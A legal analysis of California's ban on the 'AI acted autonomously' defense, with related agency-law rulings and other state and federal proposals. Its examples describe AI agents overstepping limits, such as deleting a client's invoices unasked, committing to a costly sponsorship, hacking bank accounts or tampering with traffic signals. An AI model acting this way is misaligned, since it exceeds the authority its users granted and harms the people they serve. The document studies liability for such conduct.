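# Barring the "AI acted on its own" defense: liability rules and developers' safety incentives

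## What the autonomy defense is and which legal questions it touches

The autonomy defense is the argument that a person or company is not liable for harm because its artificial intelligence (AI) system caused the harm by acting on its own. It matters most for AI agents, which pursue a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, running code or spending money, with little supervision of each step. "Autonomy" here means behavior that a system's developers and operators have not entirely fixed in advance. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) uses the word this way and sets aside its philosophical sense.

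Lawmakers and courts have started to reject the argument that an AI acted on its own. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) cites California Civil Code section 1714.46, which bars the defense, and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian ruling about a chatbot's wrong advice, and concludes that autonomy is unlikely to be a complete defense to liability. Supporters of such rules want victims compensated, but they also expect companies to vet AI more carefully if they cannot blame it for harm. Whether that is realistic depends partly on what the defense consists of, because a company that loses it may have other arguments that protect it nearly as well.

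### A deletion nobody ordered

Suppose an accounting firm buys an AI agent for office work. An employee tells the agent to tidy a client's files. The agent merges duplicates, renames some folders and then deletes six years of invoices, which nobody told it to do. The client has to pay to have them reconstructed.

The software company that built the agent is the developer, a term that also covers a company that modifies someone else's model. The accounting firm is the deployer because it put the agent into use and decided which folders the agent could open. The employee who typed the instruction is the user. The client, who never dealt with the agent, is the injured third party.

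The client would probably sue for negligence, which is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. *Introduction to Tort Law* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) lists what a plaintiff must ordinarily prove, starting with duty. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes reasonable care to everyone whose person or property its activities foreseeably put at risk. The firm and the developer therefore both probably owed some care to a client whose files the agent could open. The plaintiff must also prove breach, which means falling short of that care. The firm may have allowed the agent to delete files when it only needed to rename them, or the developer may never have tested what the agent does with folders it cannot classify.

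Causation has two parts. The first is factual cause, which means that the loss would not have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. Leaving out a confirmation prompt caused the loss if the prompt would have stopped the deletion, but not if the employee would have clicked "yes" without reading it. The second is legal cause, or proximate cause, which typically limits liability to foreseeable injuries, meaning those the defendant could reasonably have anticipated.

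The last element is damage. Courts are less willing to hear negligence claims over purely economic losses, such as lost revenue, so the client may first have to argue that the lost records count as damaged property. This difficulty could defeat the claim by itself, and it has nothing to do with autonomy.

Unlike negligence, strict liability makes a defendant pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, but van der Merwe and colleagues describe courts as quite hesitant to add new activities to this category.

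Vicarious liability is one party's liability for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. For example, an employer is liable for a crash that an employee negligently causes on company business, but ordinarily not for wrongs outside the scope of the job.

Under the categories in the Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a product defect is a fault in a product's design, manufacture or the information that comes with it. A commercial seller can be liable for injuries a defect causes, even without proof of carelessness.

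Finally, comparative fault means dividing the damages among parties according to their share of the blame. Under the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction for strict liability cases, *CACI No. 1207B. Strict Liability*, jurors assign each responsible person a percentage, totaling 100. A "person" can be an individual or a business entity, so a jury could split the client's loss among the firm, the developer and the employee, but could hardly give the agent a share.

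### What "it acted on its own" can mean

A defendant who says the AI acted on its own may be making any of several arguments. Most of them appear in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill that became California's statute. How American courts would treat these arguments is largely a guess. The California Assembly's *AB 316* (2025), the final analysis of the same bill, describes the autonomy defense as legally untested. Defendants in AI cases had instead raised other defenses, such as free speech and the federal immunity for online platforms.

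The boldest version of the defense is that the AI is a separate entity responsible for its own actions, which is how the tribunal in *Moffatt* understood Air Canada's position. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, in a June 2026 overview, raises the practical objection that an AI agent cannot pay damages or appear in court. If the accounting firm won on this point, the client would have no one to sue. The argument also doesn't answer a negligence claim, because the client is suing over what the firm itself did, such as giving the agent deletion rights, and that is the firm's conduct even if the agent is a separate entity. The argument has more force when the plaintiff needs the AI's own act or statement to count as the company's, as in a suit over a false promise.

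**An unforeseeable act.** A defendant has a stronger argument on legal cause. The firm could say that nobody could have expected the deletion, or that the deletion was a superseding cause, meaning a later, independent event that breaks the legal link between a defendant's conduct and the harm. In California, the defendant must prove a superseding cause. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), it must show that a third party acted later, that a reasonable person would find the act highly unusual, that the defendant had no reason to expect wrongful conduct, and that the harm differed in kind from what one could have expected from the defendant's own conduct. Because the instruction is about third parties, a defendant who treats the AI as one relies partly on the argument that the AI is a separate entity. The defendant can avoid that argument, since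 the case law printed with the instruction also allows some "other force" to be a superseding cause. But judges also consider whether that force operated independently of the situation the defendant created, and an agent that the firm itself switched on and gave access to seems unlikely to qualify.

Whether the harm was foreseeable then depends largely on how broadly a court describes the event. Almost anyone would predict that an agent with deletion rights will sometimes delete the wrong thing, even if few would predict that it would delete particular invoices after renaming a particular folder. The California cases support the broader description because they require foreseeability only of the general character of the harm, "not its precise nature or manner of occurrence."

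Scholars disagree about whether this is enough. Herbosch thinks it mostly is, and compares the problem of proving causation in AI cases to medical malpractice, where courts have long dealt with uncertainty about whether a treatment changed the outcome. *Operational Agency* (2026) goes further, arguing that when a developer builds a high-risk system, the system's harmful act is the very risk the developer created, so it cannot be an outside event that breaks the chain of causation. On the other side, *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that courts have been able to assign liability because either the user's control or the developer's foresight remained strong, and that agents weaken both at once. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class, but thinks this establishes only that someone owed a duty of care, not how a court should divide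 the fault.

For a deleted archive, the broad description seems right and the defense seems weak. The defense is stronger when the model's behavior is more unusual. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a model that hacks into bank accounts after a user tells it to make money, which neither the user nor the developer predicted. They say only that the hacking was "at least arguably" foreseeable to the developer. They also warn that foreseeability is a pliable concept, and that courts sometimes find an injury unforeseeable because holding the defendant liable seems unfair.

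**Exceeded authority.** The firm concedes that the agent worked for it but says the agent went beyond its assignment. This is a defense against vicarious liability, which covers only acts within the scope of the job. Yao discusses a real incident in which an agent overstepped, which the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000.

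Yao compares a person who sets a goal and leaves the means to an agent with someone who hires an independent contractor, and who is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongful methods. For an agent that abandons the goal altogether, Yao applies the distinction between an employee's "detour", a minor deviation, and a "frolic", a departure so large that the employer is no longer liable. If the agent's departure counted as a frolic, liability would shift from the user to the developer, for designing a system that could abandon its goal without checking back. The deployer could still be liable for its own negligence, since an agent can only exceed its instructions with access that somebody gave it.

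**No human intent.** Some claims, such as fraud or battery, require intent. No one at the accounting firm meant to destroy the invoices, which would defeat a claim for deliberate destruction but not one for negligence or strict liability, since neither requires intent. Even where intent matters, the argument is weaker than it looks. Lee and colleagues summarize a paper by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who observe that courts infer intent from conduct and impute it to corporations, which have no minds.

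If a court rejects only the separate-entity argument, the accounting firm can still contend that the deletion was unforeseeable, that the agent exceeded its authority and that nobody intended the result. It can cite the agent's independence as evidence on those points. It can also deny breach by showing that it limited the agent's permissions and tested it sensibly. Lee and colleagues advise defendants to do this in any case, because records of testing, access controls and approval steps help them more than blaming the agent.

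### Barring, attributing and imposing liability without fault

"Companies are responsible for their AI" can describe several kinds of rule with different effects. A rule can bar a defendant from raising a particular argument. It can attribute the AI's act to a company, so that the law treats the company as having done what the AI did. Or it can impose strict liability, so that the company pays damages no matter how careful it was.

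Some legislation on attribution predates modern AI. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, which covers electronic signatures, a contract formed by an "electronic agent" is still enforceable so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound." The law firm Baker McKenzie noted in a 2026 overview that this lets software bind a company but leaves courts to decide when attribution is appropriate. Attribution does not require treating the software as a person, since the AI is, as Gervais and Nay put it, "the means of attribution, not its target."

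The rules differ most clearly when the defendant has behaved well. Suppose the accounting firm tested the agent on copied files for a month, restricted it to one folder and kept daily backups, but the backup it needed failed for reasons no one could have spotted. If the only special rule is a bar on the autonomy defense, the client probably loses in negligence because the firm breached no duty. Under strict liability, the client wins by proving causation and damage. Attribution falls between the two. It treats the deletion as the firm's own act, so a court could ask whether a reasonable bookkeeper would have thrown out six years of invoices. That question is much harder for the firm than whether it supervised its software sensibly.

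A bar by itself therefore makes nobody liable. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), another analysis of the California bill, states that plaintiffs must still establish every element of their claims. One of the bill's supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, wrote that it would not make a plaintiff's case any easier to prove. TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, nevertheless objected that the bill risked imposing strict liability. That objection confuses barring a defense with removing the need to prove fault.

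This leaves a gap that may widen as agents improve. The legal scholar Pinchas Huberman points out that harm from a machine that learns may not be traceable to any wrongful act by its designer, manufacturer or user. The defendant then doesn't need the autonomy defense, because the plaintiff's case fails before the defense is raised.

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) proposes a "malfunction doctrine" that would fill part of the gap. A plaintiff could reach a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong if the model behaved much as a person committing a crime or an intentional wrong would, or if it clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safe performance. Barring the autonomy defense would not relieve plaintiffs of the need for that evidence.

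### The incentive question

According to the Senate committee's analysis, companies that face liability for negligent design, testing or deployment have a financial reason to invest in safety measures, thorough testing and ongoing monitoring. But the analysis adds that companies already face this liability under existing law. Barring the autonomy defense therefore gives them more reason to test, monitor and restrict their agents only to the extent that they expected the defense to defeat negligence claims. The Assembly privacy committee doubted that the defense would have succeeded anyway. If companies' lawyers shared that doubt, the bar changed their expected costs very little.

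The effect may also differ between precautions. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own systems. This problem applies to testing, since a test that reveals dangerous behavior also makes that behavior foreseeable. It applies less to restricting an agent's permissions, which doesn't require discovering a risk first. The accounting firm could have withheld deletion rights without learning of any flaw in the agent, and whether it had reason to do so depends on how much of the client's loss it expected to bear.

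## California's ban on the defense: what the statute says and leaves open

If the accounting firm is in California, a statute limits the defenses its lawyers can raise. Since January 1, 2026, section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a civil suit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The legislature passed it in 2025 as Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316). Its three short subdivisions contain a definition, the ban, and a list of what defendants may still argue.

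### The text, clause by clause

Subdivision (a) of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to produce outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments." The definition sets no minimum level of autonomy, so the ban reaches well beyond agents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) lists search engines, social media algorithms and the most advanced models as examples. Software that only follows fixed instructions, such as a script that deletes every file older than seven years, seems to fall outside the definition because it infers nothing. This exclusion matters little, because a defendant is unlikely to argue that such a script acted on its own.

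The ban applies to a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. The law firm Baker Botts reads these words as covering the whole supply chain: the companies that train the underlying model, customize it, build it into a product and deploy it. A deployer cannot raise the defense even if it knew little about how the model works, so it has reason to review its vendor contracts. "Used" also extends beyond technology companies. Liebert Cassidy Whitmore, a law firm that advises public employers, gives the example of an employer facing a discrimination claim over harm that an employee or applicant attributes to AI. In the deletion case, the words cover the developer, the accounting firm and probably the employee who typed the instruction.

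The ban applies only to defendants that developed, modified or used the AI. Suppose a criminal's AI agent breaks into a hospital's records and the patients sue the hospital for weak security. The hospital did not develop, modify or use that agent, so under the statute's wording it may still argue that the agent acted autonomously.

The ban is in subdivision (b), which provides that autonomous action by the AI "shall not be a defense" and that the defendant "may not assert" it. The first phrase concerns what can defeat a claim, and the second concerns what a defendant's lawyers may argue in court. The subdivision applies to "an action" without naming a type, so it covers claims for defamation or defective products as well as negligence. It doesn't give plaintiffs a new claim.

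Subdivision (c) preserves two things. One is "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability." The wording is awkward because a defendant must prove an affirmative defense, whereas the plaintiff must usually prove causation and foreseeability. The drafters presumably meant that defendants can still contest both. An example of an "other" defense is assumption of risk, which prevents people who knowingly accept a danger from recovering for the resulting harm. Some have suggested that AI developers could use it, though Chamberlain (2026), in *Risks Not Assumed*, argues against applying it to harms from AI.

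The statute also preserves evidence about the comparative fault "of any other person or entity." The accounting firm may therefore show that the developer never tested the agent on unlabeled folders, or that the employee gave a careless instruction. The firm would struggle to claim that the agent is itself an "entity" that shares the fault, because that would bring back the argument that subdivision (b) bars.

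Jurors may still want to blame the AI. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault in invented cases, and 36% assigned some to the AI system. After the researchers explained that an AI cannot legally bear fault, the jurors often shifted part of that blame to the victim or the AI's user instead of the company that had deployed it. A rule against assigning fault to the AI therefore doesn't ensure that the company bears that share.

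### How the bill got its exceptions

Assembly Member Maggy Krell introduced *Assembly Bill No. 316* (California Legislature, 2025) in January 2025. The first version defined AI and barred the defense without exceptions, but it covered only those who "developed or used" AI. By the end of April, lawmakers had added "modified," so the ban also covers companies that adapt someone else's model.

The bill's sponsors, the Children's Advocacy Institute and the Organization for Social Media Safety, were worried more about delay than about any court decision. The institute told lawmakers that courts had taken 25 years to apply ordinary product liability law to Amazon's marketplace, and that the median California appeal takes about a year and a half. Neither the sponsors nor the legislature's staff had much evidence of companies using the autonomy defense. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*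 (2025) reported no examples of the defense succeeding, and its only example of an attempt was *Moffatt*, the Canadian chatbot case, which the airline lost.

*Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom from the bill's sponsor, the Children's Advocacy Institute, describes another possible sign of the defense. A researcher had complained to Glimpse AI that its chatbot urged a user to commit suicide. The company declined to act and described moderating such speech as "censorship" of its AI's "language and thoughts." Although the company was not defending itself in court, the institute thought its reply foreshadowed a legal defense.

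Industry groups objected to the bill on several grounds. Chamber of Progress complained that it restricted defenses before anyone had settled when plaintiffs could sue. TechNet feared strict liability (see the previous section). A joint objection from TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce seems to have changed the bill. They wrote that they understood the aim of stopping companies from blaming an autonomous AI, but that a court might read the ban as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to foreseeability or another party's fault. The Senate committee replied that defendants could still present relevant evidence, and on September 2 the Senate added that assurance to the bill as subdivision (c).

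The Senate's floor analysis, dated the next day, still listed both groups as opponents, but a week later the Children's Advocacy Institute told the governor that the amendments had removed the opposition. The Assembly had passed an earlier version 70–1. It approved the Senate's amendments 78–0, according to *CA AB316*, a page on the legislation tracker LegiScan. Newsom signed the bill on October 13, 2025.

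Supporters presented the bill as a clarification. The Assembly privacy committee wrote that it would codify what the *Moffatt* tribunal had called "obvious," and the institute wrote that it clarified "what even the opposition agrees should be the law." The Senate Appropriations Committee, however, warned that removing the defense may improve plaintiffs' chances and encourage suits they would not otherwise have filed, according to the California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the final analysis of the bill. Each extra court day costs about $10,500. The committee also expected that state and local agencies that use AI might face more liability and higher insurance costs.

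The institute predicted less litigation because it expected the ban to prevent motions, appeals and fights over evidence, and to bring earlier settlements. Both predictions could come true if more suits are filed but each takes less time. But the institute's reasoning better explains how a clarification could matter. Even a defense that courts would eventually reject can benefit a company with expensive lawyers if arguing about it postpones payment for years. To the extent that the ban prevents this delay, it makes harm more expensive for the company, even if it changes no verdict.

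### XYZ Corp. and the injured pedestrian

The final Assembly analysis illustrates the bill with an invented company, XYZ Corp., which makes navigation software for self-driving vehicles and advertises it as extensively tested. To save money, the company has skipped several recommended safety protocols and has not adequately tested how the software responds to construction zones. When a vehicle using the software comes to an unmarked road closure, the software misinterprets the data and accelerates the vehicle, which severely injures a pedestrian.

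The pedestrian has a good negligence claim against XYZ. XYZ owed the public reasonable care and, according to the analysis, breached that duty by failing to test for ordinary road conditions. The defective software was a factual cause because the collision would not have happened without it. Legal cause is also easy to establish, because makers of navigation software should expect road closures. XYZ might argue that the vehicle's manufacturer was partly at fault for leaving out a manual override. Under the same analysis, that argument, if successful, would likely reduce the pedestrian's recovery but not eliminate it.

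The analysis then says XYZ could escape liability entirely if a court deemed the AI's autonomy an independent cause of the crash. It says courts currently weigh this defense case by case, but on the next page it calls the defense legally untested. The second description is more believable, since the analysis cites no case in which a court weighed the defense. It concludes that under AB 316, the pedestrian wins by showing flaws in XYZ's design or testing, whatever the AI "decided."

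The pedestrian would probably have won without the ban, so this example is a weak test of it. A company that never checked how its software handles construction zones can't plausibly call a construction-zone crash unforeseeable.

Suppose instead that XYZ tested construction zones thoroughly, but the software still accelerated for reasons no engineer can find. The pedestrian then probably loses, like the client of the careful accounting firm, and the ban again makes no difference.

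The ban matters more if XYZ was careless and the software did something bizarre. Suppose XYZ skipped the same tests, but at the closure the software gets into the city's traffic control system and changes the signals to clear itself a detour. Two cars collide several streets away. An injured driver can show a breach and argue that proper testing would have exposed the problem. XYZ would naturally reply that nobody expects navigation software to tamper with traffic lights. Whether the statute allows that reply depends on how subdivisions (b) and (c) interact.

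### If "autonomous" is barred but "unforeseeable" is allowed

On one reading, the statute changes very little, because XYZ can make the same argument without the word "autonomous." Its engineers testify that the software had never touched a traffic signal, that nothing in the design suggested it would, and that outside specialists were astonished. Subdivision (c) still allows this testimony because it is relevant to foreseeability. If the jury believes it, XYZ wins, as it would have in 2025.

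Most of the law firms that have commented lean this way. Lee and colleagues describe the statute as narrow and expect parties to keep disputing causation and foreseeability in court. Baker Botts considers the autonomy defense "always legally questionable" and thinks AB 316 makes explicit what courts would probably have decided anyway. O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025) treats the ban as stronger, describing defendants as responsible for the harm unless another defense relieves them, but it too accepts that they may deny causing it.

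*Operational Agency* gives a more basic reason to think the ban changes little. The plaintiff must still prove what the company should have foreseen and what reasonable care would have required. An AI's autonomy obscures both, so it can defeat a negligence claim even if the defendant never mentions it.

A second reading gives the statute more force. Courts usually assume that a legislature meant a new law to change something. If XYZ argues that the software's behavior was a superseding cause, it is arguing that the AI's independent act, not XYZ's carelessness, is legally responsible for the crash. That comes very close to the assertion that subdivision (b) forbids, and subdivision (c) preserves only "other" affirmative defenses. The final Assembly analysis supports this reading, because it describes the bill as stopping developers and users from pointing to the AI's conduct as an "independent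 cause." Under this reading, XYZ could still dispute whether signal tampering was foreseeable, but it could not ask the judge to instruct the jury that the software's own act might break the chain of causation.

A court should give little weight to one sentence in that analysis, because the final text contradicts it. There the analysis predicts that defendants will argue that the AI acted unforeseeably, and calls this "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose." Taken literally, that would bar the foreseeability argument too. The sentence is older than the exceptions. The Assembly privacy committee quoted it in May, from an earlier analysis by the Assembly Judiciary Committee, about four months before the Senate added the words that protect evidence of foreseeability.

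The second reading fits the words of the statute better, but it takes less away from defendants than it first appears to. A California defendant who pleads superseding cause must prove, among other things, that the harm differed in kind from what one could have expected. A defendant who can prove that can usually also deny that it legally caused the harm, and the plaintiff has the burden of proof on that question. So XYZ would lose the version of its argument that was harder to win. It would also lose a separate jury instruction and the chance to present the software as an independent wrongdoer, which could matter with jurors who are already inclined to blame the software.

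As with the deleted invoices, the outcome will probably depend more on how broadly the court describes the harm than on the ban. With or without AB 316, XYZ loses if the court asks whether untested navigation software might behave dangerously, but has a chance if it asks whether such software might tamper with traffic signals. Yao points out that a developer cannot predict which particular false statement a model will make, and that a user cannot predict the sequence of steps an agent will choose. A court that required such detailed foresight would excuse defendants in nearly every case about an AI agent, and AB 316 does not require the court to describe the harm more broadly.

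The ban is more likely to matter when a company was clearly careless and the harm was strange, as in the traffic-signal case, than when an AI does something that its owner did not want and that nobody can trace to a human design choice. The privacy committee expected the bill to matter most in the second kind of case. That seems doubtful, because that is where a plaintiff has the most trouble proving that anyone was careless, and the ban doesn't help with that.

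Trial judges will also have to separate evidence from argument. The accounting firm's manager can presumably testify that the agent ran for a month without deleting anything, since this bears on foreseeability, but the firm's lawyer presumably cannot argue that the agent therefore made its own decision and the firm should not have to pay. A judge could admit the testimony and instruct the jury not to treat the agent's independence as an excuse, although jurors may find it hard to consider the same facts for only one purpose. The exception also affects testing, because whatever a company learned from its own tests bears on what it could have foreseen.

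The statute doesn't settle what happens when a defendant contends that an AI agent exceeded its authority. The privacy committee asked whether the owners of a rogue AI would claim that it had acted outside the scope of its duties, but did not answer the question. A court might treat that claim as the barred defense under a different name, or as a dispute about whether vicarious liability applies at all, which the defendant can still contest.

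### No ruling yet

No court appears to have published a ruling that applies section 1714.46 in the first eleven months after it took effect, and no reported pleading appears to rely on it, so both readings are predictions of how courts will interpret it.

The product liability suits against OpenAI now consolidated in California could be an early test of AB 316. The National Law Review expects them to raise issues specific to large language models. It also describes two defenses that the legislature's analysts had noticed: free speech, which the chatbot company Character.AI invoked in *Garcia*, a Florida case, and Section 230, the federal immunity for online platforms. AB 316 blocks neither, so a company with a good argument on either one may never need to argue that its AI acted autonomously.

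The section's effective date could also complicate the first cases. Ramakrishnan cites two California suits against OpenAI, *Raine* and *Shamblin*, filed in August and November 2025, before the section took effect. A Civil Code provision applies retroactively only if it contains an express declaration to that effect, and AB 316 contains none. Plaintiffs could answer that the ban governs what a defendant may assert at trial, so applying it at a trial in 2027 would not be retroactive.

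### Vermont, Colorado and Congress

The Vermont General Assembly's *H.855* (2026) uses nearly the same ban and the same definition of AI. Its exceptions are better drafted because they list "any other affirmative defenses allowed by law" separately from evidence about causation, foreseeability and negligence. A Vermont court would therefore not have to work out how foreseeability could be an affirmative defense. The bill also expressly lets defendants present evidence of the plaintiff's own negligence, whereas California's wording refers more loosely to the fault of any other person. Neither difference resolves the conflict between barring defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously and letting them argue that the harm was unforeseeable. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* page lists the bill's referral to the House Judiciary Committee on February 3, 2026, as its last action.

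Another Vermont proposal, the General Assembly's *H.792* (2026), would make a developer liable in a product liability suit only if the plaintiff showed a lack of reasonable care, for example in the product's design. Chamber of Progress found this kind of rule missing in California. It would matter more to most defendants than losing the autonomy defense, because it would make carelessness a condition of liability. Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, which took effect on the same day as AB 316, also focuses on the defendant's conduct, and Baker Botts describes it as emphasizing intentional misconduct.

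Colorado addresses the division of fault more directly. In 2026 it replaced its earlier AI Act with SB 189, which, as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, applies to suits under the state's antidiscrimination statutes over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced. In those suits, the law divides responsibility among developers and deployers according to their relative fault. If hiring software screened out older applicants, for instance, a court would compare the vendor's conduct with the employer's.

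Colorado's rule is much narrower than AB 316, but within its scope it names the companies that share the fault, and the AI is not among them. AB 316 prevents a company from blaming the AI but lets it blame other people, and it leaves the division of the loss among them to general law. Neither law makes a company liable merely because its AI was involved, so a careful deployer can still try to show that its share is small or zero.

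Federal legislation could override some of these state rules. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the bill would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws about using or deploying them. According to an accompanying document from Trahan's office, the bill would preempt a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on labeling AI-generated content.

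AB 316 would probably survive that draft, at least in part. It limits what defendants may argue after someone has been hurt and sets no rules for building models. It also applies equally to developers and users, so it is hard to describe as "specifically" regulating development. A developer could still argue that a special rule about its liability regulates development indirectly. If a court agreed, the ban would still apply to the accounting firm but not to the developer of its agent, even though the developer probably has more control over how the agent behaves.

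A Senate proposal could reach further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on developers of the most capable models, and let the government block the release of unsafe ones. As of September 14, no text was public, so it was unclear whether the bill would override a state rule about defenses in civil suits.

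If it did, and ordinary state negligence law stayed in place, California defendants could try the autonomy defense again. The state's courts would then have to decide whether the defense was ever valid, causing the delay that the sponsors of AB 316 wanted to avoid.

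## Court rulings on agency: when a company answers for what its AI says and does

AB 316 stops a company from blaming its AI, but a plaintiff still needs a legal basis for holding the company responsible for what the AI did. Agency law is an obvious place to look, since it governs when one person's words and acts count as another's. Although the industry calls its products "agents," American agency law treats software as a tool, and the courts that have ruled against companies have mostly done the same.

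### Authority, ratification and employment

Agency law concerns a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it on the principal's behalf. The standard American summary is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) breaks the Restatement's definition of agency into four elements: the principal agrees to the arrangement, the agent acts for the principal, the principal has control, and the agent either agrees or simply does the job.

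Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot in Davos and got a sponsorship bill for 24,000 francs. If he had given a human assistant the same instructions, the assistant would have had actual authority to do whatever they reasonably understood him to want. That authority would probably have covered writing to organizers but not spending 24,000 francs.

Heyneman might still owe the money because of apparent authority. As Baker McKenzie explains, this arises when the principal's own words or conduct lead a third party to reasonably believe that the agent has authority. If Heyneman had told the organizers that his assistant was handling everything, a private spending limit would not protect him, because the organizers never saw it. Even if the assistant had neither kind of authority, Heyneman could become bound by ratification, which means accepting a deal after learning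 its terms. Giving the talk would probably count as ratification.

These three rules mostly concern contracts and statements. For accidents and other wrongs, the main rule is vicarious liability, which makes employers liable for what employees do within the scope of their jobs. Under the Restatement, someone counts as an employee for this purpose if the principal has a right to direct how they work. Chang stresses that the right counts even if it is unused, so an employer cannot escape liability by not supervising. An independent contractor, such as a roofer, usually falls outside the rule because the customer doesn't control how the roofer works.

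### Software as a tool

None of this applies directly to an AI. A comment in the Restatement states that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them." On this view, Heyneman's software could not exceed its authority because it had none. If a program malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, the legal consequences for its user are the same as with any other tool.

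A tool cannot agree to a contract, but companies use software to make contracts all the time. Two statutes cover this practice, the federal E-SIGN Act and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. Both define an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means "used independently to initiate an action or respond" to records without a person's review. The definition therefore includes the lack of human review that a defendant might offer as an excuse. Under UETA, a contract can form even if no person knew what the program did or saw the terms.

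The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters' commentary extends this to what a person's electronic agent does. The drafters reasoned that an electronic agent is a tool with no will of its own, so whoever uses it is generally responsible for the results. They thought AI might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically," and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

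Heyneman would therefore struggle to argue that no contract existed because no human agreed to it. Ordinary contract law still applies, so he could argue that the organizers must have realized the acceptance was a mistake. Neither statute helps the client whose invoices an agent deleted, because both govern transactions, not accidents.

### An airline's chatbot and a clinic's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* concerned a statement by the airline's chatbot. When Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral, the chatbot indicated that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket, but a page it linked to contradicted this. Air Canada conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund. According to Business Law Today, the airline said it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

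According to the law firm Lerners, Air Canada denied liability for information from an agent, servant or representative, "including a chatbot." The tribunal said this "in effect" made the chatbot a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission." The separate-entity argument that made the case famous is therefore partly the tribunal's paraphrase. Air Canada's position would have been weak even if a human employee had given the information, since companies are routinely held responsible for what their staff tell customers. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, for which the airline was responsible.

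Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which required a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness, reliance and a loss. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages (Thompson, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, 2024). The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and binds no court. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls it an incremental step from earlier law, which dealt with pre-programmed tools.

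A German case tested the autonomy defense more directly, because the defendant, a cosmetic clinic called Aesthetify, raised it explicitly. Two doctors who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick run the clinic. In April 2025 someone asked its chatbot whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot answered yes, and in later replies gave them two specialist titles that do not exist. Neither doctor had completed specialist training.

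Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued the clinic and has published the Higher Regional Court of Hamm's judgment of May 12, 2026. The clinic argued that its chatbot generated answers autonomously from statistical probabilities, with no human deciding what it said. It added that nobody could tell whether the question, the training data or missing safeguards had caused the error. It also said its contractor had trained the chatbot only on accurate material from the clinic.

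The court was willing to assume that the chatbot was autonomous but thought this made no difference. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already attributed the output of contract-drafting software to the company behind it, although that software also worked without a human decision each time. The clinic had chosen to put the chatbot on its website and could limit its answers. It showed this after the complaint, when it added an instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the German word for "specialist" and a filter that suppressed the word in replies. The court concluded that the chatbot was a technical means of communication, not a third party.

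The judges added that the clinic would have lost even if the case had depended on whether it took reasonable care. Patients considering surgery obviously ask about qualifications, so a conscientious clinic would have anticipated that the chatbot might invent some and prevented this before launch. This follows the broad approach to foreseeability described earlier, since it was enough that false answers on this subject were likely, without anyone having to predict the particular title. The court left open whether a leading question from the user would change the result.

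The court ordered the clinic not to repeat the claims, threatened fines of up to €250,000 for each culpable violation, and awarded the association €260 for its warning letter. The judgment comes from a higher court than *Moffatt*, but it was not yet final in June, when CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reported that the judges had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

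DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable for chatbots on their own websites, though it found no similar American decision as of June 2026. That reading goes somewhat beyond *Moffatt*, which formally required carelessness. But Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the tribunal seems to have inferred carelessness from little more than the wrong answer. An airline with good testing records might have done better.

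### Google's AI Overviews

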